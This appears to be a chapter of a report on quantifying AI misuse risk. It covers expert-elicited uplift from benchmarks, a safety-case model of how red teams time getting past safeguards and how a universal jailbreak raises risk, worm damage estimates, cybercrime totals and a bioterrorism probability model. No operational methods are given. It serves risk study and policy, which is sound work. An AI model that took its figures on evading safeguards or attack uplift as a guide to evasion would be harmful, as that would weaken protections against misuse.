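Trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model and every step of an attack. Murray and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, therefore ask experts to translate benchmark scores into probabilities. They begin by breaking an attack into steps and estimating the chance of success at each step for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They draw these initial estimates from historical records and case studies, then have a specialist review them. To test the review, they once falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three.

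Murray and colleagues then choose an indicator for each step, which in practice is a benchmark. It must contain tasks that resemble the step, researchers in the field must accept it as a meaningful measure, and the best models must still score well below the maximum. For convenience, the team also wants realistic tasks that an analyst can rank by difficulty, and it excludes benchmarks marked by another AI system, since changing the marker would make old scores incomparable. The team accepts that uplift trials are more comprehensive evidence, but prefers benchmarks because they are cheap and apply to many models.

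Some benchmarks come with a natural measure of difficulty, such as how long the first human team took to solve each task in a competition. For the others, a language model ranks the tasks in several ways, the researchers combine the rankings, and experts check the order. The researchers then pick about five tasks from easy to hard. For each one, they ask the experts how likely a group of criminals with full access to a model would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could solve. A model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts are supposed to consider what else such a model could probably do. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

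The analyst interpolates for models whose ability falls between two of the five tasks. Suppose a gang without AI has a 20% chance of succeeding at some step, and the experts raise this to 35% for a model that can solve the third task and to 50% for one that can also solve the fourth. A model halfway between them would get 42.5%, an uplift of 22.5 points on that step. The analyst finds the chances for the other steps in the same way and combines them. Modest gains can compound. If an attack has five steps and a model raises the chance at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all five goes from 3.1% to 7.8%. Murray and colleagues save the experts' time by not asking about steps where the cyber attackers already succeed more than 85% of the time. One attack scenario can still take up to a month of part-time work by people who know both AI and the relevant field.

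Once the experts have answered, an analyst can estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark results in an afternoon, much faster than any trial. SaferAI has used the method for nine kinds of cyber attack. But the estimates are still expert judgements about hypothetical models, and experts have done badly on a similar question. Specialists and superforecasters who had not seen the laboratory trial's results predicted that 12% of participants without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. The predicted uplift of 15 percentage points is well outside the range that the trial's counts support. This is one case, from a field where benchmarks are a poor guide to manual work. Experts may do better with cyber attacks, which are carried out on computers, as the benchmarks are.

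The method also assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, but real models sometimes solve a difficult problem and fail at a simple one. And the mapping can't extend past the benchmark's hardest task. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model scores 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. When a model nears the top of a benchmark, experts can say what that level of skill implies, but they can't distinguish the model from a stronger one until someone writes harder tasks.

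### Success as a matter of time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) analyze uplift in terms of the time an attacker needs in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. In theirs, a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm must show that its safeguards are good enough.

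Their calculation rests on two curves. The first, p(t), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in an amount of time t. The second, f(t), describes how long attackers persist before they give up. Averaging the first over the second gives the chance of success for a typical attempt, and multiplying by the number of attempts per year, a, and the damage per success, D, gives the yearly risk:

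R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

A developer calculates expected harm twice, once with the success curve for a world without the AI model and once with the curve for the model with its safeguards on. Clymer and colleagues call the difference uplift. Because it is an amount of expected harm, it corresponds to marginal risk in the terms used so far, and only the change in average p is uplift in the narrower sense.

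Experts estimate the success curve for the unprotected model from tests of its capabilities. To get from there to the curve with safeguards, the developer hires a red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that an attacker might make, and the developer records how long each red-team member takes to obtain useful answers. Bans get separate treatment. Red-team members keep their accounts, but the developer adds to their recorded time whatever a real user would need to get round the ban. The result is E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. If an attacker would send the unprotected model Q requests per month, then

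p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The safeguards stretch the curve to the right, so an attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and more people give up before their chance has risen much.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year at some crime and each success costs $50 million. An attacker would send 20 requests a month to an unprotected model, and the red team finds that evading the safeguards adds a month for every 20 requests. The safeguards therefore double the time needed, so an attacker achieves in three months what would have taken six weeks without them.

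| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Chance without AI | Chance with unprotected model | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 6 months | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Average attempt | | 0.8% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Expected harm per year | | $4m | $33m | $9.5m |

The unprotected model adds $29 million a year to the expected harm, and the safeguarded one adds $5.5 million. The safeguards cut uplift from 5.8 to 1.1 percentage points. With the safeguards on, more than half of the successes come from the one attacker in ten who persists for six months, so the estimate depends heavily on a small group we know little about. One way to estimate how long attackers persist is Righetti's rule of thumb from terrorist planning, that half of those still trying give up with each doubling of the time required. Under that rule,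 safeguards that double the work would halve the number of people who reach any given stage.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they list six assumptions:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it, which is also the minimum for counting as an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
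3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers send a safeguarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing much from more.

They concede that some of these assumptions are false but hold that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is hard to do for the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed. If releasing the safeguarded model in the example raised attempts from ten to 15 a year, expected harm would be $14.25 million, which is $10.25 million above the baseline. A cautious developer who assumed 15 attempts both with and without the model would have estimated an increase of only $8.25 million, because the larger number also raises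 the baseline. To cover the true increase, the developer would have had to assume almost 19 attempts.

The fifth assumption causes an error in the other direction when safeguards are very strong, because the equation can then give an attacker who uses the model a lower chance of success than one who has no AI. In practice, such an attacker would soon stop using the model. A developer should therefore never let the curve with safeguards fall below the curve without AI, because the calculation would then wrongly count the model as preventing crimes.

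### Safeguards and restricted access

Since safeguards can change uplift this much, researchers need to report which version of the model their participants used. Hong and colleagues turned the safety classifiers off, so their figures roughly describe the unprotected model. In the computer-based trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, which is a poor result for the safeguards of mid-2025. But those participants were answering test questions, and a filter that lets through one virology question may still stop a long series of requests that add up to a weapon.

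Developers have since begun to release one model in versions with different safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this public version automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic judged at the time that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It kept this division when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas, and Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.

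One underlying model therefore has at least two values of p, and a risk estimate has to combine them. In the fraud example from earlier, a criminal without the model succeeds 5% of the time. Suppose the unprotected model would raise this to 15%, and the weaker model that handles risky requests would raise it to 6%. If one criminal in ten gets past the filter, the average chance of success is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 15%, or 6.9%. Uplift falls from ten points to 1.9, which is still more than the 1.5 points that the invented regulator could tolerate at 200 tries a year. To meet that limit, the filter would have to stop all but about one criminal in 18.

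Vetting works differently, because it reduces the number of attackers who have access but leaves p high for those who do. If one of the 200 tries came from somebody with a stolen Mythos account, the average chance of success would rise only from 6.9% to about 6.94%, so the leak hardly matters for a crime like this. For an attack that could kill a million people, a single capable person inside a vetted organisation might account for most of the remaining risk, and an average over all attackers would not show that. In such cases it is better to calculate the risk separately for attackers with and without access, then add the results.

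Safeguards can also fail after release, when far more people try to get round them than any red team could employ. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets any request past the safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the limit, because attackers still need time to use the answers. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be in time. This margin depends on the kind of attack, and it disappears if attackers need only a few answers to do the damage within days. Their method also doesn't suit models whose weights anyone can download, because a user who has removed the safeguards from a private copy faces no further delay and the developer cannot restore them.

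## Estimating the harm of a successful attack

The last factor in the product is the consequence h, the average harm that a successful attack does. Before measuring it, an analyst has to decide which harms count. A company hit by ransomware may pay the criminals, hire consultants to rebuild its systems, lose a month's sales and leave its customers short of parts. If the victim is a hospital, patients may die. Some losses to the victim may not be losses to the economy as a whole, such as sales that a competitor picks up.

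An analyst can at least state which of these costs a figure includes. A harder problem is that h is an average, and for many kinds of attack a handful of extreme cases determine it.

### How a few large losses dominate the average

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very large values are rare, but not rare enough to stop mattering to the average. Suppose that among successful attacks of some kind, each tenfold increase in loss is roughly five times rarer:

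| Loss per success | Share of successes | Contribution to the average | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 80% | $0.8m | 3% |
| $10m | 16% | $1.6m | 6% |
| $100m | 3.2% | $3.2m | 11% |
| $1bn | 0.64% | $6.4m | 23% |
| $10bn | 0.16% | $16m | 57% |
| All | 100% | $28m | 100% |

The typical successful attack costs $1 million, but the average is $28 million. More than half of that average comes from the one success in 625 that costs $10 billion. An analyst with records of 100 successes has an 85% chance of having none of these $10 billion cases among them, and would then estimate an average of about $12 million.

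The result also depends on the largest loss the table includes. If one in five of the attacks in the last row cost $100 billion, the average would double to about $57 million, even though the cost of more than 99.9% of successful attacks would be unchanged. An analyst who knows a great deal about ordinary attacks may therefore still make a large error in estimating h.

### What two worms cost, and what they might have cost

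A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Their main cases are WannaCry, which North Korea released in 2017, and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine later that year. These may be the costliest cyber attacks in history. Both relied on hacking tools that a group had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published.

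To estimate the harm from NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mostly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), the only academic estimate they found that explains its method. Eight large companies outside Ukraine reported $1.8 billion in losses. Their customers' profits fell by a further $7.3 billion compared with similar firms that did not buy from the eight. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 money. This may be too high, because competitors gained some of the lost business and some sales were only delayed, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian firms, and Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

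The evidence on WannaCry is weaker. If each of its 230,000 infections had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion. The paper treats this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from the losses of English hospitals gives about $1 billion. But scaling two published figures for the English health service, £5.9 million and £92 million, in proportion to the world economy, as a footnote does, gives $4.4 billion to $68 billion. The paper's range of $1–4 billion is reasonable, though the hospital data do little to support it.

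Both worms could have done much more harm. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher triggered after about seven hours by registering a web address. NotPetya was built to spread mainly inside Ukraine. Microsoft had also issued a patch, a software update that closes the hole, one or two months before each attack. Halstead and Righetti try several ways of estimating the damage without these limits:

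| Method | Implied damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours at the same rate and no computer has the patch | $6bn to $3.9tn | Assumes that nobody responds |
| The world loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine reportedly did | $408bn | Rests on a minister's unverified claim |
| Owners replace 5% of the world's computers | $25bn as published | Leaves out lost business |
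| Scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's | $85bn to $193bn | Parts of the calculation are unpublished |

The third figure appears to contain an arithmetic error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, which at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion. The trillions in the first row are implausible because a worm slows down as it runs out of vulnerable machines, which gives people time to disconnect the rest. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst versions would have cost around $100 billion in 2017. Security has improved since then, so they treat that figure as near the top of what is possible now and propose a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

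They do not use this range consistently. When they run their risk model on the survey answers, the range starts at $1 billion, and another calculation uses $10–100 billion. A lognormal distribution is a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors. If each range is the middle 90% of one, lowering the bottom from $10 billion to $1 billion cuts the median loss from $39 billion to $12 billion, but the average only from $54 billion to $39 billion. The average depends mainly on the top of the range, which is based on Lloyd's scenarios and the authors' judgement.

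### The worm survey

Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in July and August 2025. All 13 superforecasters but only four of the experts answered again in December 2025 and January 2026. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report. Before answering, respondents read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

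The survey compared two scenarios. In the first, AI improves no further. In the second, a study finds that frontier AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, develop an "elite exploit". An elite exploit is code that remotely takes control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. Halstead and Righetti count only about nine found in real attacks from 2020 to 2025, all the work of states or specialist firms. The survey also assumed that anyone could download the AI model and use it without safeguards.

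The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class it multiplies the chance that a member is capable of launching a damaging worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, then

expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × h

The bracket is the chance that at least one class attacks during the year. Halstead and Righetti's central estimates put it at about 4% without further AI progress, with nearly all of that coming from states. Individual hackers are much more willing to attack but can't yet build the weapon. Halstead and Righetti concede that they should have modeled the number of attackers separately, because it is currently hidden in the figure for willingness.

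The added harm depends heavily on whether the AI would also help with the other steps in building a worm. Halstead and Righetti give a professional hacker who already has an elite exploit an 8% chance of completing a worm within a year. If that chance stays the same, the scenario adds less than two percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, or about $0.6 billion in expected damage at an average loss of $39 billion. If the AI makes the other steps easy too, it adds about 20 points and $8 billion. These simplified figures leave out any help to other classes of attacker, but they cover most of Halstead and Righetti's own estimate of roughly $1–10 billion a year in added damage. They think an AI able to write such exploits would likely be good at the other steps as well, which supports the upper part of that range.

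The survey also asked for the risk directly, without going through the model's separate terms. The median answers were:

| Question about 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10bn, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with the new capability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15bn | $10bn |
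| The same, with the new capability | $67bn | $33bn |

The chance of a $10 billion attack roughly triples in both groups. Expected damage rises three- to fivefold, although the abstract gives the range as two- to fivefold. Both methods therefore imply that the capability would have a large effect, but the direct answers imply an extra $23 billion or $52 billion a year, far more than the model's $1–10 billion.

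Part of the gap arises because the model counts only the first major attack of the year, and part probably comes from rare but extremely damaging attacks. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even without further AI progress. That possibility alone adds $1–10 billion to expected annual damage. The same group's 35% chance of a loss between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $0.35 billion. The paper's range for h excludes the trillion-dollar cases.

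Halstead and Righetti find the direct estimates of current damage implausible because they are about ten times higher than the historical record suggests. The estimates are probably too high, but the record is also weak evidence. It consists of two attacks since 2009 that cost about $11 billion in total, $10 billion of it from NotPetya. WannaCry alone might have raised the historical average tenfold if it had had no kill switch. The risk model's medians are biased low, because N × p × h requires the average, and the median of a skewed distribution lies below its average.

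The report's summary gives median forecasts for the arrival of this capability of 2031 from experts and 2029 from superforecasters, while its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts now look conservative. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Expert teams with large computing budgets had produced the exploits that Anthropic described, and none met every part of the elite definition. But the authors could not rule out that a freely available model of this strength, without safeguards, would meet the condition in their scenario. Anthropic did not release Mythos publicly and at first gave it only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems. The capability may therefore already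 exist, with restricted access preventing most attackers from using it.

### How defenders change the harm

The damage from a worm depends on how quickly people install patches. AI can help attackers find and exploit flaws, and help software companies find and patch them, but it does less to get millions of users to install the patches. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of popular software now probably install a patch within two weeks to three months. They expect more capable AI to raise the risk before patches are installed. After six to twelve months, defenders may begin to benefit as companies release new software that AI has already checked for flaws. An estimate of h for the month after a model's release could therefore be much too high for the following year.

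Defenders also learn from attacks. After the worms of the early 2000s, Microsoft began issuing regular patches and made automatic updating the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Large worm attacks then became much less common. If a first attack costs $20 billion and leads companies to make changes that limit a second to $5 billion, the two attacks cost $25 billion, whereas doubling the first loss gives $40 billion. For this reason, the authors model only the first major attack, though they note that it could also inspire imitators.

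The survey tested two ways of helping defenders. In one, companies keep the model on their own servers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. In the other, major software firms and vetted security researchers get unrestricted access for four months before anyone can download the model. The median respondent in each group expected both policies to reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but individual answers varied widely. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough to fix so many flaws.

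Some attacks would also take far more work to scale up than a worm does. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* works backwards from a $100 billion loss to an event that would cause it, a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyber attack on a grid, and an attacker would have to coordinate operations against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI concludes that a $10 billion grid attack may be a more useful basis for a capability threshold. Working backwards from a loss is a good check on the tail of a harm estimate, because the analyst has to describe an event that could cause a loss that large.

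### The cost of cybercrime as a whole

Most cybercrime causes harm through many smaller incidents. To estimate the added harm from these crimes, an analyst can multiply existing losses by the percentage increase that AI might cause, if those losses are known. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and found that published totals range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Their own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in business losses and repairs, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence.

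Published totals differ partly in what they count. Some cover only attacks on computers, while others include online fraud. Some count only money that reaches criminals, while others add repairs, security spending, lost sales or stolen designs. Databases of well-known incidents overstate the typical loss, and police reports miss most victims. Companies that sell security products may also gain publicity from large estimates. Halstead and Righetti report that estimates of the damage from one worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a single congressional hearing in 2003.

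Estimates of harm based on complaints to the FBI depend heavily on how the reported losses are adjusted. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by ten, assuming that victims report only a tenth of losses, and by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world's, which gives about $630 billion. If victims instead report 90% of losses, the total is about $70 billion. Neither figure includes the cost of repairs or defence.

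On the central estimate of $500 billion, AI would have to increase cybercrime damage by 20% to add $100 billion a year, by 2% to add $10 billion and by 0.2% to add $1 billion. Estimates of total damage are too uncertain to reliably reveal even a 20% increase. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware and criminals' discussions of AI tools.

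The $500 billion cybercrime total is also a poor benchmark for worm damage because it excludes business interruption, which the worm study includes. In the smallest of the Lloyd's scenarios, lost productivity, lost consumption and the knock-on losses to other firms make up $76 billion of the $85 billion total. Most of that damage would not count under the definition used for cybercrime. The cybercrime total also includes security spending, so it can rise when companies spend more on protection, even if criminals steal less.

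### Deaths and dollars

Neither study puts a value on lives. Lukosiute and colleagues exclude death and reduced quality of life, which they list as indirect costs, and Halstead and Righetti count only economic damage. If a ransomware attack killed hospital patients, neither total would include a value for their deaths.

To add such harms to financial losses, an analyst needs to put a dollar value on a death. Economists usually derive one from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life.

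The dollar value placed on a life can change which of two attacks ranks as more harmful. Suppose one attack costs $10 billion and kills nobody, while another costs $1 billion and kills 2,000 people. At $2 million per life, the second attack does $5 billion of harm and ranks below the first. At $10 million per life, it does $21 billion and ranks above it. Readers who see only the combined figure can't apply a different value, so it is better for developers to publish deaths and financial losses separately as well. This is particularly useful when comparing cyber attacks with engineered epidemics, whose harm is mainly deaths.

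Financial losses can be a misleading measure of harm even when nobody dies. Ukraine's reported loss from NotPetya was about $560 million, a small part of the worldwide total, but its income per person was 10 to 20 times lower than in other affected countries. Losing the same sum hurts a poorer household more, so Halstead and Righetti think that most of the loss in welfare may have fallen on Ukrainians. Valuations of life have the same problem if they depend on what people can afford to pay. Early reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued lives in proportion to national income, so a death in a poor country counted for much less than one in a rich country. Using a single worldwide value per life avoids this, but the total will still give more weight to financial losses in rich countries unless the analyst adjusts those too.

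## Multiplying the terms and comparing the result with a limit

Multiplying estimates of attempts, success and harm is easy, but interpreting the result is harder because each estimate has a wide range and that uncertainty carries into the product. Righetti does this calculation for a lone attacker who tries to start an epidemic, then compares the result with a stated level of harm.

### The bioterrorism estimate, group by group

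His model has six terms. He multiplies the number of people in a group by the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory, and by the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as suppliers' checks and the police. This gives the number of capable people. He then multiplies that number by the yearly rate at which such people would try, by the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people (his definition of an epidemic), and by the average number of deaths in such an epidemic.

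The evidence for the chances of success is thin. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. A forecasting survey implied laboratory success rates of about 11% for biology PhDs and 1% for science graduates, and he used 20% and 1%. One of his estimates for the practical obstacles assumed four steps with a 30% chance of failure at each, which gives about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of completing all four. For the chance of an epidemic, he multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads, then rounded the result up from 16% to 20%.

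Righetti's main AI scenario begins with two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In a planning exercise, judges rate AI-assisted attack plans at 7 out of 9, whereas teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. He then raises the laboratory success rate for science graduates from 1% to 11%. He assumes that the rate would double for biology PhDs and rise tenfold for everyone else, and that the two less qualified groups would try twice as often.

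| Group | People | Could make a virus | Overcome obstacles | Capable people | Tries per million a year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No further AI progress** | | | | | | |
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 20,100 | 0.3 | 0.12% |
| Science graduates | 20m | 1% | 33% | 66,000 | 0.03 | 0.04% |
| Others | 200m | 0.1% | 33% | 66,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Total | | | | 152,100 | | 0.17% |
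| **AI scenario** | | | | | | |
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 40% | 67% | 40,200 | 0.3 | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 20m | 11% | 33% | 726,000 | 0.06 | 0.87% |
| Others | 200m | 1% | 33% | 660,000 | 0.02 | 0.26% |
| Total | | | | 1,426,200 | | 1.4% |

(The original table labels the fourth column as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation treats it as the share who get through.)

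Without further AI progress, biology PhDs account for 70% of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for 63%. Only one of the changed inputs, the extra ten points for science graduates, would come directly from a trial. The others, including the doubled attempt rates, are judgements. Without that doubling, the total would be about 0.8%.

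Models from mid-2025 probably fell short of the laboratory threshold. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, even the top of the interval for uplift was below ten points. The trial in the scenario uses more experienced people and a longer period, so this result is only a rough guide to how it would have turned out.

### Why a simulation gives different numbers

Righetti's published figures, 0.15% a year without further AI progress and about 1.0% in the AI scenario, are lower than the totals in the table. The difference is larger for deaths. At his average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the table implies about 4,300 and 34,000 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000 and 14,000.

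Righetti obtained the published figures by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value for each term from its range and multiplied the values together, doing this 100,000 times. He reports the median, which half of the products exceed, and the range that holds the middle 90%.

In a lopsided distribution, the median can be far below the average. His 90% range for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million. His point value of 2.5 million is therefore close to the average, while the simulated median mostly reflects the 1 million median.

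The same effect appears in another of his scenarios, where AI also helps attackers identify dangerous viruses. He raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by half, from 20% to 30%, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. The new range for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic is 10% to 60%, which has a geometric mean of about 24%.

Adding up the groups pushes the median the other way. His median estimates for the yearly chance of an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% in the three groups. These sum to 0.5%, but the median for all groups together is 1%. In any one draw, at least one group may well have an unusually high value, which raises the total.

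Part of the gap comes from an inconsistent input. Righetti puts the share of less qualified people who would overcome the practical obstacles at 33% in his summary, 26% in his detailed tables and 50% in the text that introduces one of those tables. With 26%, the point values give 0.16% and 1.1%, close to the published figures. With 50%, they give 0.20% and 2.0%.

The choice between median and average has a bigger effect. The published figures seem to be wrong for their purpose, because they are medians and expected harm is by definition an average. Lognormal distributions fitted to his results suggest an average of 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without further AI progress and 58,000 to 79,000 in the AI scenario. If his ranges are right, the numbers he calls expected deaths are about four or five times too low.

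His eleven reviewers arrived at a smaller effect of AI when they filled in the same model:

| | No further AI progress (90% range) | AI scenario (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
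| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

These are medians of the reviewers' answers, and they hide strong disagreement. On several terms, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

### The $100 billion comparison

To compare deaths with a limit in dollars, Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice. The 12,000 extra deaths in the AI scenario then come to $105 billion a year. His summary gives the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, as $100 billion. He concludes that a model with these capabilities would meet it.

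An estimate so close to the line can fall on either side of it:

| Basis | Extra deaths a year | Value per death | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's medians | 12,000 | $8.75m | $105bn |
| The same, with a lower value from his appendix | 12,000 | $3m | $36bn |
| The reviewers' medians | 6,000 | $8.75m | $53bn |
| Averages fitted to Righetti's results | 50,000–70,000 | $8.75m | $440–610bn |

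The limit is also less definite than the summary suggests. OpenAI's definition, which Righetti quotes in his conclusion, covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". 12,000 deaths would meet that definition, but $105 billion in damage probably would not.

More seriously, the definition covers how bad a harm is, not how likely it is. Any epidemic in Righetti's sense kills at least 10,000 people, so it counts as severe however unlikely it is, and an attacker could cause one without AI. By comparing the definition with a yearly average, Righetti treats it as a limit on expected harm, which OpenAI did not set. His other comparison avoids this problem by plotting the scenarios on the matrix from the British government's National Risk Register, which has separate axes for likelihood and impact. The AI scenario moves the risk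 into a more worrying category on that matrix.

### Nine models of cyber attack

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine calculations of the same general kind for cyber attacks. They classified attacks by attacker, target and method, and discarded combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical or unlikely to benefit from AI. Among the rest, they favoured combinations with recorded past cases. They then compared the yearly damage expected if attackers make little or no use of AI with the damage expected if they have unrestricted access to the best models of late 2025.

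| Attack | Attackers | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to businesses | Amateurs | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | Low-skilled criminals | Higher |
| Theft of passwords for resale | Low-skilled criminals | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Organised criminals | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | Organised criminals | Higher |
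| Ransomware against large firms | Organised criminals | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Highly capable groups | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Highly capable groups | Higher |
| Espionage | The most capable states | Lower |

To estimate the chance of success, the team divides an attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the aims an intruder may pursue, such as entering a network or moving between machines. They assume that the attack works only if every step does:

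P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given success in". This condition matters because attackers who have completed a difficult step are likely to be more competent than average. Righetti similarly assumes that people who succeed in the laboratory are better than others at getting past practical obstacles.

Human specialists estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, ransomware against small firms. Even that model required about 50 estimates from each of nine specialists, and the team had to approach 43 people to find them. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the five experts, and one human specialist looked through the results for implausible values.

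The simulation then draws all the terms from one expert at a time, because someone who is pessimistic about one term is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert expects ten successful attacks a year, each causing $1 million in damage, and another expects 100, each causing $10 million. Their yearly totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. If the simulation instead chose an expert at random for each term separately, the average would be about $303 million.

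AI increased expected damage in seven of the nine models. The two decreases may be side effects of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as ransom size, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline range for a ransom is $1 million to $100 million, with $5 million most likely. The average is about $20 million. If a simulated expert keeps $5 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to $2–8 million, the average falls to $5 million and expected damage drops by three quarters. The team observed this kind of narrowing in both models, along with written reasoning that the AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers more than they helped.

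The seven increases are also not independent findings, because one language model supplied the estimates for at least six of them. In the one case where the team could compare them, human specialists expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, by more than a factor of ten in places. The simulated panel may therefore have underestimated the effect in the other risk models too.

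Murray and colleagues divide the total increase in damage among the terms on a logarithmic scale to see which contribute most. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves attempts per attacker unchanged, and raises success by 50% and damage per success by 20%. Total damage rises to 3.6 times its original level, and the increase in attackers accounts for 54% of the change, success for 32% and damage per success for 14%. No single term contributes the most in all nine models, but attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. In the model of data theft with purchased passwords, AI did not improve the attackers' chance of success, but expected damage rose with a large increase in the number of attacks, so a test of uplift alone would have missed the rise.

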